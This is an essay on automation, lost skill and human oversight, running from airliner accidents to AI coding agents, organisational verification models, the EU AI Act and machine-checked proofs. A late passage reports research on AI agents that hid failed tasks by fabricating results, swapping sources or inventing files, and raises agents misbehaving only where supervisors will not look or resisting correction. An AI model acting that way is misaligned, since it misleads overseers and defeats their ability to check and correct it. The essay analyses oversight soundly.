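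Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who used agents in August and September 2026. Of these, 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code agents produce. About half said they carefully reviewed most or all of it anyway. Yet 61% of these careful reviewers often approved at least one type of agent action without looking closely, as did 67% of the other developers. These actions included running destructive commands and reading files that contain passwords or other secrets. A developer who reads only the code will miss such actions, because an agent can delete data or expose a password and still produce good code.

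Knowing the risks did not seem to make people more careful. Among developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't heard of one. The difference remained after the researchers allowed for how often and how long people had used agents. For most types of action, developers working on safety-critical systems also reported giving approval without close review more often than other developers did.

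These figures come from volunteers describing their own habits. The researchers discarded nearly two-thirds of the 583 submissions, mostly because people had completed them too quickly. Developers can also be wrong about their own work. Wu and colleagues cite an experiment with early-2025 tools in which experienced programmers believed that AI had sped them up when they had taken 19% longer.

Leaving an agent's actions without close review may also be a good decision, for example when a developer lets the agent run freely on a sealed-off copy of a system. Neither the interviews nor the survey measured how many faulty lines or harmful actions got through, the figure that matters most for the argument about supervision.

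Checking everything takes time and effort. Even with GitHub Copilot, an earlier assistant that suggested code as they typed, programmers spent about a fifth of their time verifying its suggestions. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI system's marking of 82 test answers, less than 15 seconds for each. Participants often tried to check every one, and found this ineffective and frustrating. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 83% said agents reduced their workload, but 63% found at least half of the listed supervision activities very or extremely demanding.

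### Experts who forget and beginners who never learn

No one seems to have published a before-and-after study of programmers who use agents, comparable to the Polish study of endoscopists. Experts who delegate their coding practise it less, but half of the developers Wu and colleagues studied said they worked without an agent when they wanted to understand a problem deeply or practise a skill. That much practice might be enough to keep them competent. The simulator studies of pilots suggest that recent practice matters a great deal, but nobody knows how much a programmer needs.

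The evidence for never-skilling is better, and it can also affect experienced programmers. Shen and Tamkin's participants were mostly experienced, yet those given AI learned less about the Trio library. Experienced programmers still have to learn each new library, so one who always delegates the unfamiliar parts to AI could keep all of their old skills and still become less able to check current code.

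*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, over a much longer period, from 2018 to 2025. Users whose records showed stronger signs of AI replacing practice improved more slowly. This did not hold for users on the rosters of two elite competitions, the International Collegiate Programming Contest and the International Olympiad in Informatics. The researchers suggest that qualifying for such contests filters out people who let AI do their practice for them. But they inferred AI use from practice records, and someone losing interest in programming might both turn to AI and improve more slowly.

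An employer could easily overlook never-skilling. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that the data companies and researchers collect on AI adoption mostly show people using skills they already have, with little evidence of whether anyone is learning new ones. A software company might do well for years while its senior programmers can still catch an agent's mistakes, much as the plants of Bainbridge's day relied on former manual operators.

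### The comparison with calculators and compilers

People have given up skills before without much harm. Edutopia's *Powerful Studies to Read on Artificial Intelligence* observes that calculators did not destroy mathematics, and argues that schools should ask when AI helps or hinders learning. Programmers already rely on compilers to translate their code into instructions for the machine. Few could write those instructions by hand today, and they seldom need to. By this reasoning, programmers who use agents are giving up a skill that is losing its value and gaining more useful ones, such as specifying exactly what they want and checking whether they got it.

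There is some evidence for these new skills. The developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed had learned to divide up work for an agent, and some had a sense of what it usually got wrong. Wu and colleagues cite records from millions of sessions with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. Experienced users more often let it act without asking for approval, but they also interrupted it more often. They may have learned to ignore routine requests and step in when something looks wrong, although the records cannot show whether they stepped in at the right moments.

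The comparison of agents to calculators and compilers is weakest on reliability. Those tools so rarely make mistakes that almost nobody checks their work. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 41% of developers said they often found parts missing or broken after an agent reported a job complete. Better agents will make the comparison more accurate, but if Bainbridge was right, people will also get worse at catching the errors that remain. Mitchell and colleagues add that people cannot adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because a search engine only returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions.

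The new skills of specifying and checking an agent's work may also depend on the old skill of writing code. When an agent could not produce a good enough plan, one of the developers interviewed wrote the crucial piece of code and gave it to the agent to work from. Thirteen of the 17 developers had been programming for at least seven years. It is still unknown whether someone who has written little code could learn the new skills equally well.

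A company could test whether programmers trained with agents can supervise them by randomly assigning some new programmers to train with agents and others to train mostly without them. After a year, it could give everyone agent-written code with planted errors and let them use any tools they liked. If those trained with agents caught as many errors as the others, the comparison with calculators would look sound, even if they wrote code slowly by hand. If they caught fewer, they would be poor supervisors however much they produced. A further test without AI would show whether they could take over the work themselves. Experienced programmers could take the same tests before they start using agents and again a year later, which would distinguish deskilling (losing a skill) from never-skilling (never acquiring it).

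Employers could collect some of this evidence during ordinary work by planting known errors to see whether supervisors notice them, as Mitchell and colleagues recommend. Keeping a comparison group away from AI for a year would be harder. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and in the second, about a quarter did so despite a stricter warning.

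## What the cases have in common and where they differ

A programmer who approves an agent's faulty code and a pilot who lets the plane lose too much speed have both failed to notice that they need to step in. The table compares the accidents and tests by which part of the takeover failed first, the state of the skill people needed, how much time they had and how the design contributed. It leaves out the regulators' campaign for manual flying because that was an attempted remedy, not a takeover.

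| Case | Failed first | State of the skill | Time available | What the design contributed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air France 447 | Executing | Mostly never taught | 46 seconds before the continuous stall warning | No message named the fault, and the flight director called for a climb |
| Turkish Airlines 1951 | Noticing | Captain's stall recovery perhaps decayed | 24 seconds before the stick shaker | The autothrottle used a faulty altimeter |
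| Asiana 214 | Noticing | Autothrottle mode poorly taught | 28 seconds before anyone added thrust | The autothrottle stopped controlling speed |
| Colgan 3407 | Noticing | Stall response perhaps never learned | Seconds | Little |
| Lion Air 610 | Diagnosing | Never taught | Less than 13 minutes | Software acted on one broken sensor |
| Ethiopian 302 | Executing | Blocked by a trim wheel too heavy to turn | Just over three minutes | The same software, plus competing alarms |
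| Royal Majesty | Noticing | Present but unused | More than 30 hours | A one-second chirp and two small codes |
| John S. McCain | Diagnosing | Never taught | About five minutes | Nothing made clear which station had the steering |
| Pilots in simulators | Keeping track of the flight | Partly decayed | Varied | The computer normally did the tracking |
| Laboratory and driving tests | Noticing | Present | Usually seconds | A reliable system gave little reason to check |
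| Polish endoscopists | Noticing | Decayed or briefly lapsed | One examination | The software pointed out growths |
| Finnish accountants | Noticing | Partly decayed, partly never learned | Months | The program hid a step that its replacement lacked |
| Programmers learning with AI | Diagnosing errors | Never learned | 35 minutes | The assistant left fewer errors to practise on |

### Noticing comes first

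In six of the eight accidents, the crew failed to notice or diagnose the problem, and any mishandling of the controls came later. Some of these classifications are debatable. For example, the Air France pilots also failed to connect the loss of airspeed readings with the drill for it, so their accident could count as a failure of diagnosis. The eight accidents are also a small and skewed sample.

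Manual skill may matter more than this count indicates, because it gives a crew time to think. The BEA pointed out that the safety model for airliners relies on pilots to control the flight path first and then diagnose the fault. On Flight 447, the loss of control also made the situation impossible to understand, so control and diagnosis failed together, which the BEA called a "common failure mode".

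Extra time helps only after somebody has noticed the problem. The Royal Majesty's officers had thirty hours and the accountants had months, but they were no better at noticing that something was wrong than pilots who had half a minute.

In most of the cases, people missed the problem because everything they normally looked at still seemed right. The ship's map showed it on course, and the accountants' spreadsheets looked complete. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) shows how much people depend on a visible sign to notice a problem. In the experiment, 36 programmers worked on tasks with an AI agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes had a defect that made the automatic checks fail, and sometimes had a defect that the checks missed.

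The participants readily spotted defects that made the checks fail, but often missed silent defects, which did not, while feeling highly confident. Some ran general checks that could not have exposed the defect, and others saw evidence of it but misread it. The same people did both kinds of task, so a general lack of skill cannot explain the difference, although the silent defects may also have been harder to find. In earlier interviews by Dissanayake and colleagues, one person said they became more careful only after an AI cited an article that did not exist.

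### Where the evidence for decay is good

The accidents are weak evidence that automation erodes skill. In most of them, the crew had probably never learned the skill they needed or could not use it. Skill loss is a plausible factor in the captain's performance at Amsterdam and in some of the Air France pilots' coarse handling, but training and design explain at least as much in both accidents.

Tests of skill are more informative because researchers can compare people who differ in recent practice. People who stopped flying for months forgot procedures sooner than they lost the ability to control the aircraft, and working pilots who had done less recent flying by hand flew less precisely. US rules for private flying reflect a similar difference. According to *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, a pilot can legally fly alone by sight after almost two years without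 flying, but loses the right to fly on instruments, which takes more mental work, after only six months.

Taking the tool away also shows what people can do without it, but a drop in performance doesn't always mean they have lost skill. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), people solved arithmetic or reading problems with AI for 10 to 15 minutes and then lost access to it. They then did worse and gave up more often than people who had never had it. That is too little time to forget arithmetic, so the likelier causes are lower effort and a habit of waiting for help.

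The same explanation could apply to the Polish endoscopists, and Bauer (2026) notes in *The Institutional Window* that the paper about them has a corrigendum. The Finnish accountants are a better example of real loss because they still could not do the work after months of trying, although nobody had tested them beforehand.

Skills do decay, but the best evidence comes from less dramatic cases than the crashes that made the idea famous. An airline that read only the accident reports might spend its whole training budget on hand-flying, even though many of the crews in those crashes needed a clearer display or an explanation of an automation mode.

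### When rarer failures cause more losses

Better automation may make the whole system safer even where people get worse at taking over. Suppose the automation fails with probability p on any flight, and the crew recovers from a failure with probability r. The probability of losing the aircraft is then p(1 − r). The table uses invented numbers to show what can happen when engineers make failures ten times rarer.

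| | Failures per million flights | Share recovered | Aircraft lost per million flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old system | 1,000 | 99% | 10 |
| New system, crews slightly worse | 100 | 95% | 5 |
| New system, break-even | 100 | 90% | 10 |
| New system, crews much worse | 100 | 85% | 15 |

If automation failures become ten times rarer but the share that crews recover from falls from 99% to 95%, the loss rate halves. If that share falls to 85%, the loss rate rises by half. In general, when failures become k times rarer, safety improves only if the share of failures that crews do not recover from grows by a factor of less than k. Here the unrecovered share starts at 1%, so safety improves only if it stays below 10%.

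The rule implies that better automation is most likely to backfire where people are very good at recovering from its failures. If crews had recovered from only half of the failures to begin with, losing their skill could at most double the unrecovered share, so making failures ten times rarer would always leave fewer unrecovered failures. With crews who recover 99% of the time, failures would have to become more than 100 times rarer before the airline could ignore the crew's skill.

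Recovery also depends on noticing the failure, diagnosing it and carrying out the right action. Suppose crews notice 90% of failures, correctly diagnose 90% of those they notice, and carry out the right action in 99% of those they diagnose. They then recover from about 80% of failures. Perfect handling would raise this only to 81%, whereas noticing 99% of failures would raise it to 88%. So more practice at the controls can achieve little when the display hides the fault, unless steadier handling also gives the crew time to work out what is wrong.

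There are good reasons to expect r to fall as p falls. One is the complacency that Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh observed. Another is that engineers tend to fix the common and well-understood failures first, so those that remain are stranger and harder to recover from, even for operators who have lost no skill or attention.

The formula also ignores false alarms. A person who takes over from a machine that was working properly can also cause an accident. *Human versus automation in responding to failures* sets out a method for deciding whether a person or a machine should detect failures. The method therefore takes into account the false alarms and misses of both, and the consequences of each kind of error.

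The long fall in fatal crashes suggests that the overall loss rate has gone down. It does not show whether pilots have become better or worse at recovering, since p may have fallen faster than r.

### Safety with the machine and ability without it

A good safety record can also hide how well people would do the job without the machine, because the record depends on both together. Safety can improve even as people's ability to work unaided collapses. An organisation that wants to take the work back needs people who can do it alone for as long as the machine stays off. Recovering from a brief failure and switching the autopilot back on demands much less of a pilot than flying by hand for a month.

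*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) shows how this could happen even to a well-run organisation. In its mathematical model, staff look for errors with help from an automatic checker that is sometimes unavailable, and managers decide how much to spend on keeping the staff in practice. The table gives the results for the weakest and best checkers in the paper's illustration.

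| | Errors caught while the checker works | Errors caught when it first fails |
|---|---|---|
| Least informative checker | 86.8% | 75.0% |
| Most informative checker | 99.3% | 21.5% |

With the best checker, extra human skill catches few additional errors, so practice no longer seems worth its cost and the managers stop paying for it. The model assumes that they foresee the loss of skill, so they are not complacent. They accept the loss because doing so is cheaper on average.

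These percentages come from numbers that Gan and Gan chose, not from any real organisation. The result also depends on the checker replacing human skill, and Gan and Gan acknowledge that some tools make expert judgement more valuable. But the mechanism is plausible, and it fits the decisions the Finnish firm's managers made.

In the same illustration, if the organisation accepted costs about 15% higher, staff with the best checker could keep enough ability to catch at least half of the errors during any interruption. Staff could also catch more errors by flagging more work as suspicious during the interruption. If they wrongly flagged 20% of sound work instead of 5%, they would catch 50.6% of errors at the start of the interruption instead of 21.5%, though someone would then have to sort through the false alarms.

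Bauer, who runs a compliance consultancy, reaches a similar conclusion with a different model. As AI fails less often, people have to work through a larger share of cases themselves to keep their skill. In Bauer's illustration, software developers need to stay engaged in 75% of cases if AI fails in 30% of them, and radiologists in 92% if it fails in 10%. These figures look too pessimistic, because the model assumes that people learn only when the AI fails. Simulators and planted errors could also teach them without a real failure.

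### Taking the work back

Whether an organisation can reverse its delegation depends on how much ability remains and how quickly people can rebuild it. If retraining starts only after a failure, there is a gap before it takes effect. Gan and Gan calculate that if new training takes four periods to take effect and people lose a tenth of their ability in each period, an organisation must start with 37% more ability than the minimum it needs to avoid falling below that minimum before the training helps.

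Some researchers think the loss could become permanent. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) models people who learn from the work they still do themselves and hand more of it to AI whenever AI does it better. If AI is less capable than a fully skilled person, the model has two stable outcomes. People who start above a skill threshold stay skilled, while those who start below it delegate more, learn less and end up dependent on AI. This dependence is hard to escape because people who have little skill and do little of the work almost stop learning.

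The Finnish accountants had lost much of the skill and still relearned the work with outside help, so the loss is not always permanent. In the model, people with almost no skill have very little capacity to relearn, but outside teachers can greatly increase it. A permanent loss is more likely if every organisation automates the same task at about the same time, because then nobody with the skill is left to hire.

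It does not always matter that people perform poorly without automation. As *Adaptive Complementarity in Human-AI Systems* (2026) points out, delegation can free people to learn more valuable skills, including how to supervise. A hospital may have little need for older surgical techniques, but it has to know that it will not need them, which it cannot learn from its current results.

The amount of work people delegate is also a poor guide to whether they can still do it themselves, because someone who delegates nearly everything may still do it well and someone who delegates half may be unable to do that half. An organisation can learn from its ordinary records how safe its work is with the machine on, but it has to turn the machine off to measure unaided ability. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) tested people without AI in two problem-solving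 studies. Those who had kept thinking for themselves while using AI did better once it was gone, though the studies could not show that their thinking caused the better results.

American nuclear regulators already require both practice and testing. According to Gan and Gan, a licensed reactor operator must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts every three months, or complete 40 hours under supervision before returning to duty. Operators also take an annual operating test. They can complete their shifts while the plant runs smoothly, without showing that they could handle a failure. The annual test can measure that ability if the examiners include failures the operators have not rehearsed.

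## How a society that delegates to AI differs from a cockpit

A reactor operator has to pass a test every year, but most people who hand work to AI never have to show that they could still do it themselves. Several researchers expect the problem Bainbridge found in control rooms to spread to whole societies. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People hand more and more tasks and decisions to AI.
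2. They lose the skills they no longer use, and newcomers never acquire them.
3. People need those skills to notice an AI system's failures and to resume the work.
4. So the more a society delegates, the less able it is to reverse the delegation.

Much of the evidence for this comes from pilots. Some differences between a society and a cockpit weaken the argument, while others strengthen it.

### From lost skill to lost influence

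In *Ironies of artificial intelligence*, Endsley argues that Bainbridge's problems apply equally to AI as long as people must make up for its deficiencies. The problems come from the change in the person's job, so a different kind of machine does not remove them. Mitchell and colleagues make a similar argument about people who supervise AI agents, and Gan and Gan make one about organisations that rely on automatic checkers.

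Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because they depend on human work. Workers can strike, consumers can spend their wages elsewhere, and a state funded by taxes on its citizens' labour has a reason to listen to them. If AI did most of the work, people would lose much of this leverage, perhaps permanently, even if no AI system ever tried to seize power. Kulveit and colleagues write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping this.

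Unlike Bainbridge, they argue that people could keep all their skills and still lose the power to use them. A pilot loses almost nothing by switching off an autopilot. A company that takes work back from AI may lose customers to competitors that don't, so it may leave the AI in charge even when its staff could do the job.

Skill does play a part in their account through what they call anticipatory disinvestment, in which firms and individuals stop paying for training in work they expect AI to take over. A student who expects AI to do most translation in ten years has little reason to become a translator now. In the cases from aviation and accounting, people lost skills after a machine took over the work, but a society could lose them before the machine is good enough to do the work.

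*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, observes that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. This matters because a serious failure or a long pause would give people a reason to start practising again.

### How much people have delegated so far

Software is probably among the fields that delegate the most to AI. By October 2026, AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026).

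That may be changing quickly. In an interview published on 29 November, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its growing capabilities (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). Here the term means AI systems that help scientists design, train and debug their successors. Neither report shows whether the programmers could have made the same changes without AI, as they would need to do if they took the work back.

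Some evidence also suggests that people don't always lose skills when they get a powerful tool. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites two reviews, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, in which calculators improved students' problem-solving. It also cites an analysis of 57 studies, covering more than 400,000 older adults, in which people who used technology had a lower risk of cognitive impairment. But in another study it cites, habitual users of satellite navigation had a steeper decline in spatial memory over three years.

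These findings conflict less than they appear to. People seem to lose the skills they stop practising, but a tool can leave them plenty to practise. Pupils with calculators usually still learn arithmetic and have to decide what to calculate, while a driver who follows spoken directions may not navigate at all. The study of older adults did not test any particular skill, and people with healthy minds may just be more likely to use technology. AI may leave people less to practise than a calculator does, because it can also decide what to calculate, but *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* treats this as a hypothesis with little support so far.

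### More time and more help than a pilot has

An airline crew may have only seconds to take over, but a society often has months. The Finnish accounting firm survived even though it needed about two years to relearn its work. Gan and Gan's model shows how much difference time could make. Staff who had relied on the best automatic checker caught 21.5% of errors when it first failed, 62.6% after five periods of retraining, and 71.5% after ten, which was only about six percentage points behind staff who had used the weakest checker. The periods have no fixed length.

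Organisations can also find faults over time that nobody would see in a single case. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, describe several layers of oversight in a hospital. A radiologist corrects an AI-written report on the spot, which is the only one of these layers that a cockpit crew in trouble has. System designers check results over many cases for drift in the AI's accuracy, and a compliance officer can order retraining based on patient reports.

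The case for applying cockpit findings to a whole society is weaker because a society can have more time to react than a pilot, but this holds only when somebody notices the failure and the work can wait. A society that let AI run its power grid might have no more time than a pilot does.

A society also has more people who can step in than a cockpit does. If one hospital's doctors have lost a skill, another hospital's may still have it. Gan and Gan point out that an organisation may need little or no human reserve if a second checking system still works well enough, or if the organisation can safely delay the decision or suspend the service.

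A company whose AI supplier fails can switch to another, much as the Pentagon did. This is a strong reply to the claim that people need the old skills to recover from an AI failure. But the company remains as dependent on AI as before, so switching does not help people who want humans to make the decisions again.

### Faults that strike everywhere at once

Backup systems are most useful when they fail for different reasons. Suppose each of two AI checkers misses one error in 100. If their mistakes are unrelated, one error in 10,000 gets past both. If the second checker also misses half of the errors that the first misses, one in 200 gets past both, fifty times as many.

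In *When Not to Automate*, a paper from a research lab at the bank Santander, Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica (2026) argue that AI systems tend to fail together when conditions are unfamiliar, ambiguous or hostile. People make many mistakes too, but usually different ones, so a company that removes people loses a safeguard that its other machines cannot replace. Gan and Gan add that a person and a second AI can also fail together, for instance if both rely on the same incorrect reference material.

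Aircraft seldom fail together in this way. Every 737 MAX carried the same flawed software, but a false sensor reading had to trigger it, so the two crashes came more than four months apart. Regulators could then ground the fleet while airlines flew other aircraft. A faulty update to a popular AI model could reach thousands of organisations on the same morning. They would all need the same few experts, and some might have no other system to use. The risk of simultaneous failure makes a society more vulnerable than a cockpit and reduces the benefit of having many people and institutions to call on.

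### Users without licences and failures without alarms

Pilots learn to fly by hand before they rely on an autopilot, and regulators keep checking them. Gan and Gan note that to fly a type of aircraft, an American airline pilot must have made at least three take-offs and landings in it in the previous 90 days. Most people who use AI have no comparable training, and no rule requires them to stay in practice. Doctors and accountants need qualifications, but these generally don't test whether someone who has used AI for years can still work without it. A society therefore starts from a worse position than an airline, so evidence from well-trained pilots may understate the problem.

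Ordinary users may not realise that they have lost track of what is happening. Endsley describes a survey of Tesla drivers in which 46% believed Autopilot improved their situation awareness, while 45% reported more complacency and 21% relied on it too much. Both can be true, since a driver with less to do can look around more and may also stop paying attention. But Endsley reports a meta-analysis of 37 studies that found very little relationship between how aware people were and how aware they thought they were, so people who have lost track can still feel in control and see little reason to check.

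An autopilot usually sounds an alarm when it disconnects, but the crews at Amsterdam and San Francisco had no such alarm when their autothrottles stopped holding speed. Silent failures like these are probably more common with AI, which can give a wrong answer in the same fluent style as a right one. Users may learn from experience where a system tends to go wrong, but Endsley warns that a system that keeps learning can change without their knowledge.

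Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which AI agents that could not complete a task actively hid this from the user by giving unsupported results, replacing sources they could not open with others, or making up files. Mitchell and colleagues worry that an agent able to predict what its supervisor will not inspect could misbehave only there.

The MAX software also worked against the pilots, but it followed a fixed rule and could not choose when to act. An AI system that resisted correction might be able to choose. Gan and Gan point out that an attacker would choose the moment when an automatic checker fails, because people are then least ready to do its work. Their model does not include such an attacker, and we cannot estimate from autopilot accidents how likely one is. If AI systems did behave this way, taking back control would be harder than it was for the pilots in these accidents.

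### Work that people could never do

Pilots could fly before autopilots existed, so they have an earlier skill to return to, but people have never done some of the work that AI now does. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, that he had found with the company's AI. The proof is 17 million lines long, and someone who read one line per second, day and night, would need more than six months to read it.

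Mathematicians lost no skill when AI wrote this proof, because none of them had been able to prove the hypothesis. If the AI disappeared, people would go back to what they could do before, and they would keep the proof.

Dependence is more dangerous when people need the AI's work every day. If engineers built a power grid that only AI could balance, switching off the AI would shut down the grid, however well the engineers had kept up their skills. Kulveit and colleagues expect much AI work to be too fast, large and complex for people to oversee. For plants that fail too fast for an operator to respond, Bainbridge advised automating the response or not building the plant. That advice applies to AI better than her advice about practice does, because practice can't restore a skill that nobody ever had.

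### The safety record of airliners

The most obvious objection to this is that flying became much safer while pilots handed more of it to machines. Barnett and Reig Torra calculated in *Airline safety* (2024) that one passenger died for every 350,000 boardings worldwide between 1968 and 1977, compared with one for every 13.7 million between 2018 and 2022, which makes flying about 39 times safer. IATA counted seven fatal accidents in 40.6 million flights in 2024, or about one in 5.8 million. Endsley cites a study that found only 26 accidents involving confusion about automation at major airlines between 1972 and 2013, fewer than one a year.

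If automation had weakened pilots' skills enough to outweigh its benefits, these figures should have worsened. They are good evidence against the claim that delegation makes a system more dangerous overall.

But the accident rate measures only safety with the machine, which can improve while people's ability to work without it declines. In Gan and Gan's illustration, the organisation with the best checker misses 8.8% of errors over a long period that includes interruptions, compared with 15% for the organisation with the weakest checker. During the interruptions alone, the organisation with the best checker misses more errors, 41.3% compared with 23%.

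Airlines have also never needed to take flying back from the autopilot permanently. A crew takes over for a few minutes, or for the rest of a flight, and the next crew switches the autopilot on again. A society might want to take decisions back for good because it no longer trusted an AI system or the company that controlled it. Aviation accident records can't show whether people could do that.

Automation made flying safer in combination with licensed pilots, regular simulator checks, investigators who published what went wrong, and regulators who could ground a fleet. Few organisations that use AI have similar safeguards. Aviation's record is therefore better evidence for delegating to AI with such safeguards than without them.

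### What European law will require

The European Union's AI Act is meant to keep people in control of the AI systems it classes as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, companies must design these systems so that overseers can understand the systems' limits, detect anomalies and interpret the output. Overseers must also be able to disregard or reverse a decision, stop the system safely and "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. When a system identifies people remotely from features such as their faces, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border control.

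Another article requires organisations that use high-risk AI to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Gan and Gan point out that the Act does not specify how those people should stay competent once AI does the routine work, or how to check that they could manage without it. An overseer who was skilled when appointed could be far less skilled by the tenth year and still hold the post.

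*Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, notes that the Act makes the companies that provide AI responsible for making overseers aware of automation bias. It concludes that this focus does not deal adequately with design and working conditions as causes of the bias. A provider can warn caseworkers about over-reliance, but their employer decides how much time they get for each case. Awareness is also a weak remedy. In a survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who had heard of a security problem involving agents approved agents' actions without close review more often than those who had not.

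None of these oversight duties applies yet. An amendment adopted in 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk AI until 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). One reason was that the technical standards were late. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards, which covers quality management.

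Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, writes that the EU only gave itself more time. She objects that the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems, but a more basic worry is that it requires something people cannot do.

### Whether people can do what the law assumes

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 laws, proposals and official guidelines from around the world, covering decisions such as whether a judge should release a defendant whom an algorithm has rated as low-risk. Green found that most research contradicts the policies' assumption that people can reliably oversee such algorithms. He argues that the policies therefore give governments false confidence in faulty algorithms and let agencies and suppliers shift blame onto the employee who approved the decision.

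Gaube and colleagues also warn of an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but have no real means of doing so. The fatal MAX accidents come closer to this description than the Tempe crash, where the operator did have the means.

Green's evidence complicates the argument about lost skill. If people were poor at correcting algorithms from the start, losing skill isn't the main problem, and regular practice at the old task may not make them good overseers. A judge can be excellent at deciding cases but bad at recognising when a risk score is wrong.

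Green would require agencies to justify an algorithm before adopting it. They would have to publish evidence that the algorithm suits the decision and that the proposed human oversight works, and the public would have to review and approve the plan. Agencies should bear this burden of proof, but a test before adoption measures people who have not yet come to rely on the algorithm. Agencies would have to repeat the test every year or two to find out whether these people could still do the job.

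### Measuring the ability to check

Gan and Gan propose a test that an organisation could repeat. It plants known errors in work that experts have otherwise verified, takes the automatic checker away, and counts how many errors the staff catch and how much sound work they wrongly flag. The second count matters because someone who rejected everything would catch every error. The two counts combine into one score:

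d′ = z(share of errors caught) − z(share of sound work flagged)

Here z converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve. Staff who catch 50% of errors and wrongly flag 5% of sound work score 0 − (−1.645), or 1.645. To catch 90% with the same rate of false alarms, they would need to score 2.926. Gan and Gan measure skill by squaring the score and subtracting 0.25, the result for people without special training. By this measure, going from 50% to 90% takes about 3.4 times as much skill, so a demanding standard could be much harder to meet.

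A test with 100 faulty and 100 sound cases could tell those two levels apart. It could not reliably detect the single-period decline that Gan and Gan assume, so an organisation would need larger tests or several years of results. Such tests also measure only how well people find the kinds of error that the testers thought to plant.

Gan and Gan suggest that once an organisation knows how much skill it needs, it should require a minimum amount of practice without AI and regular unaided tests, much as nuclear regulators do for reactor operators. The proposal directly addresses the gap in the AI Act, but no one has yet shown that it works with AI.

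Mitchell and colleagues concentrate on how people work while the AI is running. They propose that overseers write down their own judgement before seeing the AI's, so that it cannot sway them, and that nobody who benefits from an approval be allowed to give it. They also suggest watching for reviews that get shorter while approvals stay as frequent. They admit that this monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance and that people may dislike systems designed to stop them relying on AI too much.

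Rodríguez Arias and colleagues propose that a company consider the loss of skill before it automates a job. The company gives the knowledge at risk a score from 0 to 1, based on how hard the knowledge is to write down (40%), how irreversible its loss would be (30%) and how critical the role is (30%). If the score reaches 0.70, the company keeps the human role. In their example, a senior role that takes five years' experience and expert judgement scores about 0.56, so the company could still automate it, subject to further checks on resilience, regulation and public trust.

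The method also warns of "automation debt" when machines do at least 80% of the work in a process, measured by time, unless regulations require a human at one of the steps. A single legally required supervisor in a five-step loan process is enough to cancel the warning. That exception is hard to defend if Green is right, because the supervisor may be unable to catch the AI's mistakes. The lab chose the weights and thresholds through internal discussions and has tried the method only on simplified descriptions of jobs. The method does at least make managers ask what they would lose, which the Finnish firm's managers apparently did not do before buying their program.

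### Proofs that a computer can check

For some work, people may not need to check the AI's output. A person states in a formal language what the AI has to prove, the AI writes a proof, and a separate program checks every step against fixed rules. The person does not have to be able to find the proof or even follow it. The program does not get tired or complacent, and because it does not learn from data, it is unlikely to make the same mistakes as the AI.

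The Riemann proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language designed so that a computer can check proofs. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) reports that the volunteers who maintain Lean certified the proof as correct the day after its release. No human reviewer could have done that by reading the proof.

The same method works for some software. In October 2026, Anthropic reported in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that its model Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in some cases after first having to fix bugs it found. Experts had earlier needed 20 person-years to verify one operating-system kernel, the core program that controls a computer. A proof that a program cannot crash in a certain way is much better protection than approval of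 the code by a tired programmer.

But a proof guarantees only what its statement covers. Some of Anthropic's proofs apply only to inputs up to a set size, and a program without memory errors can still do the wrong thing. People therefore have to know the work well enough to state what they want, and they could lose that skill too if they left the statements to AI. Proofs also do little for a hiring decision or a medical diagnosis, because nobody knows how to define a correct one in a formal language.
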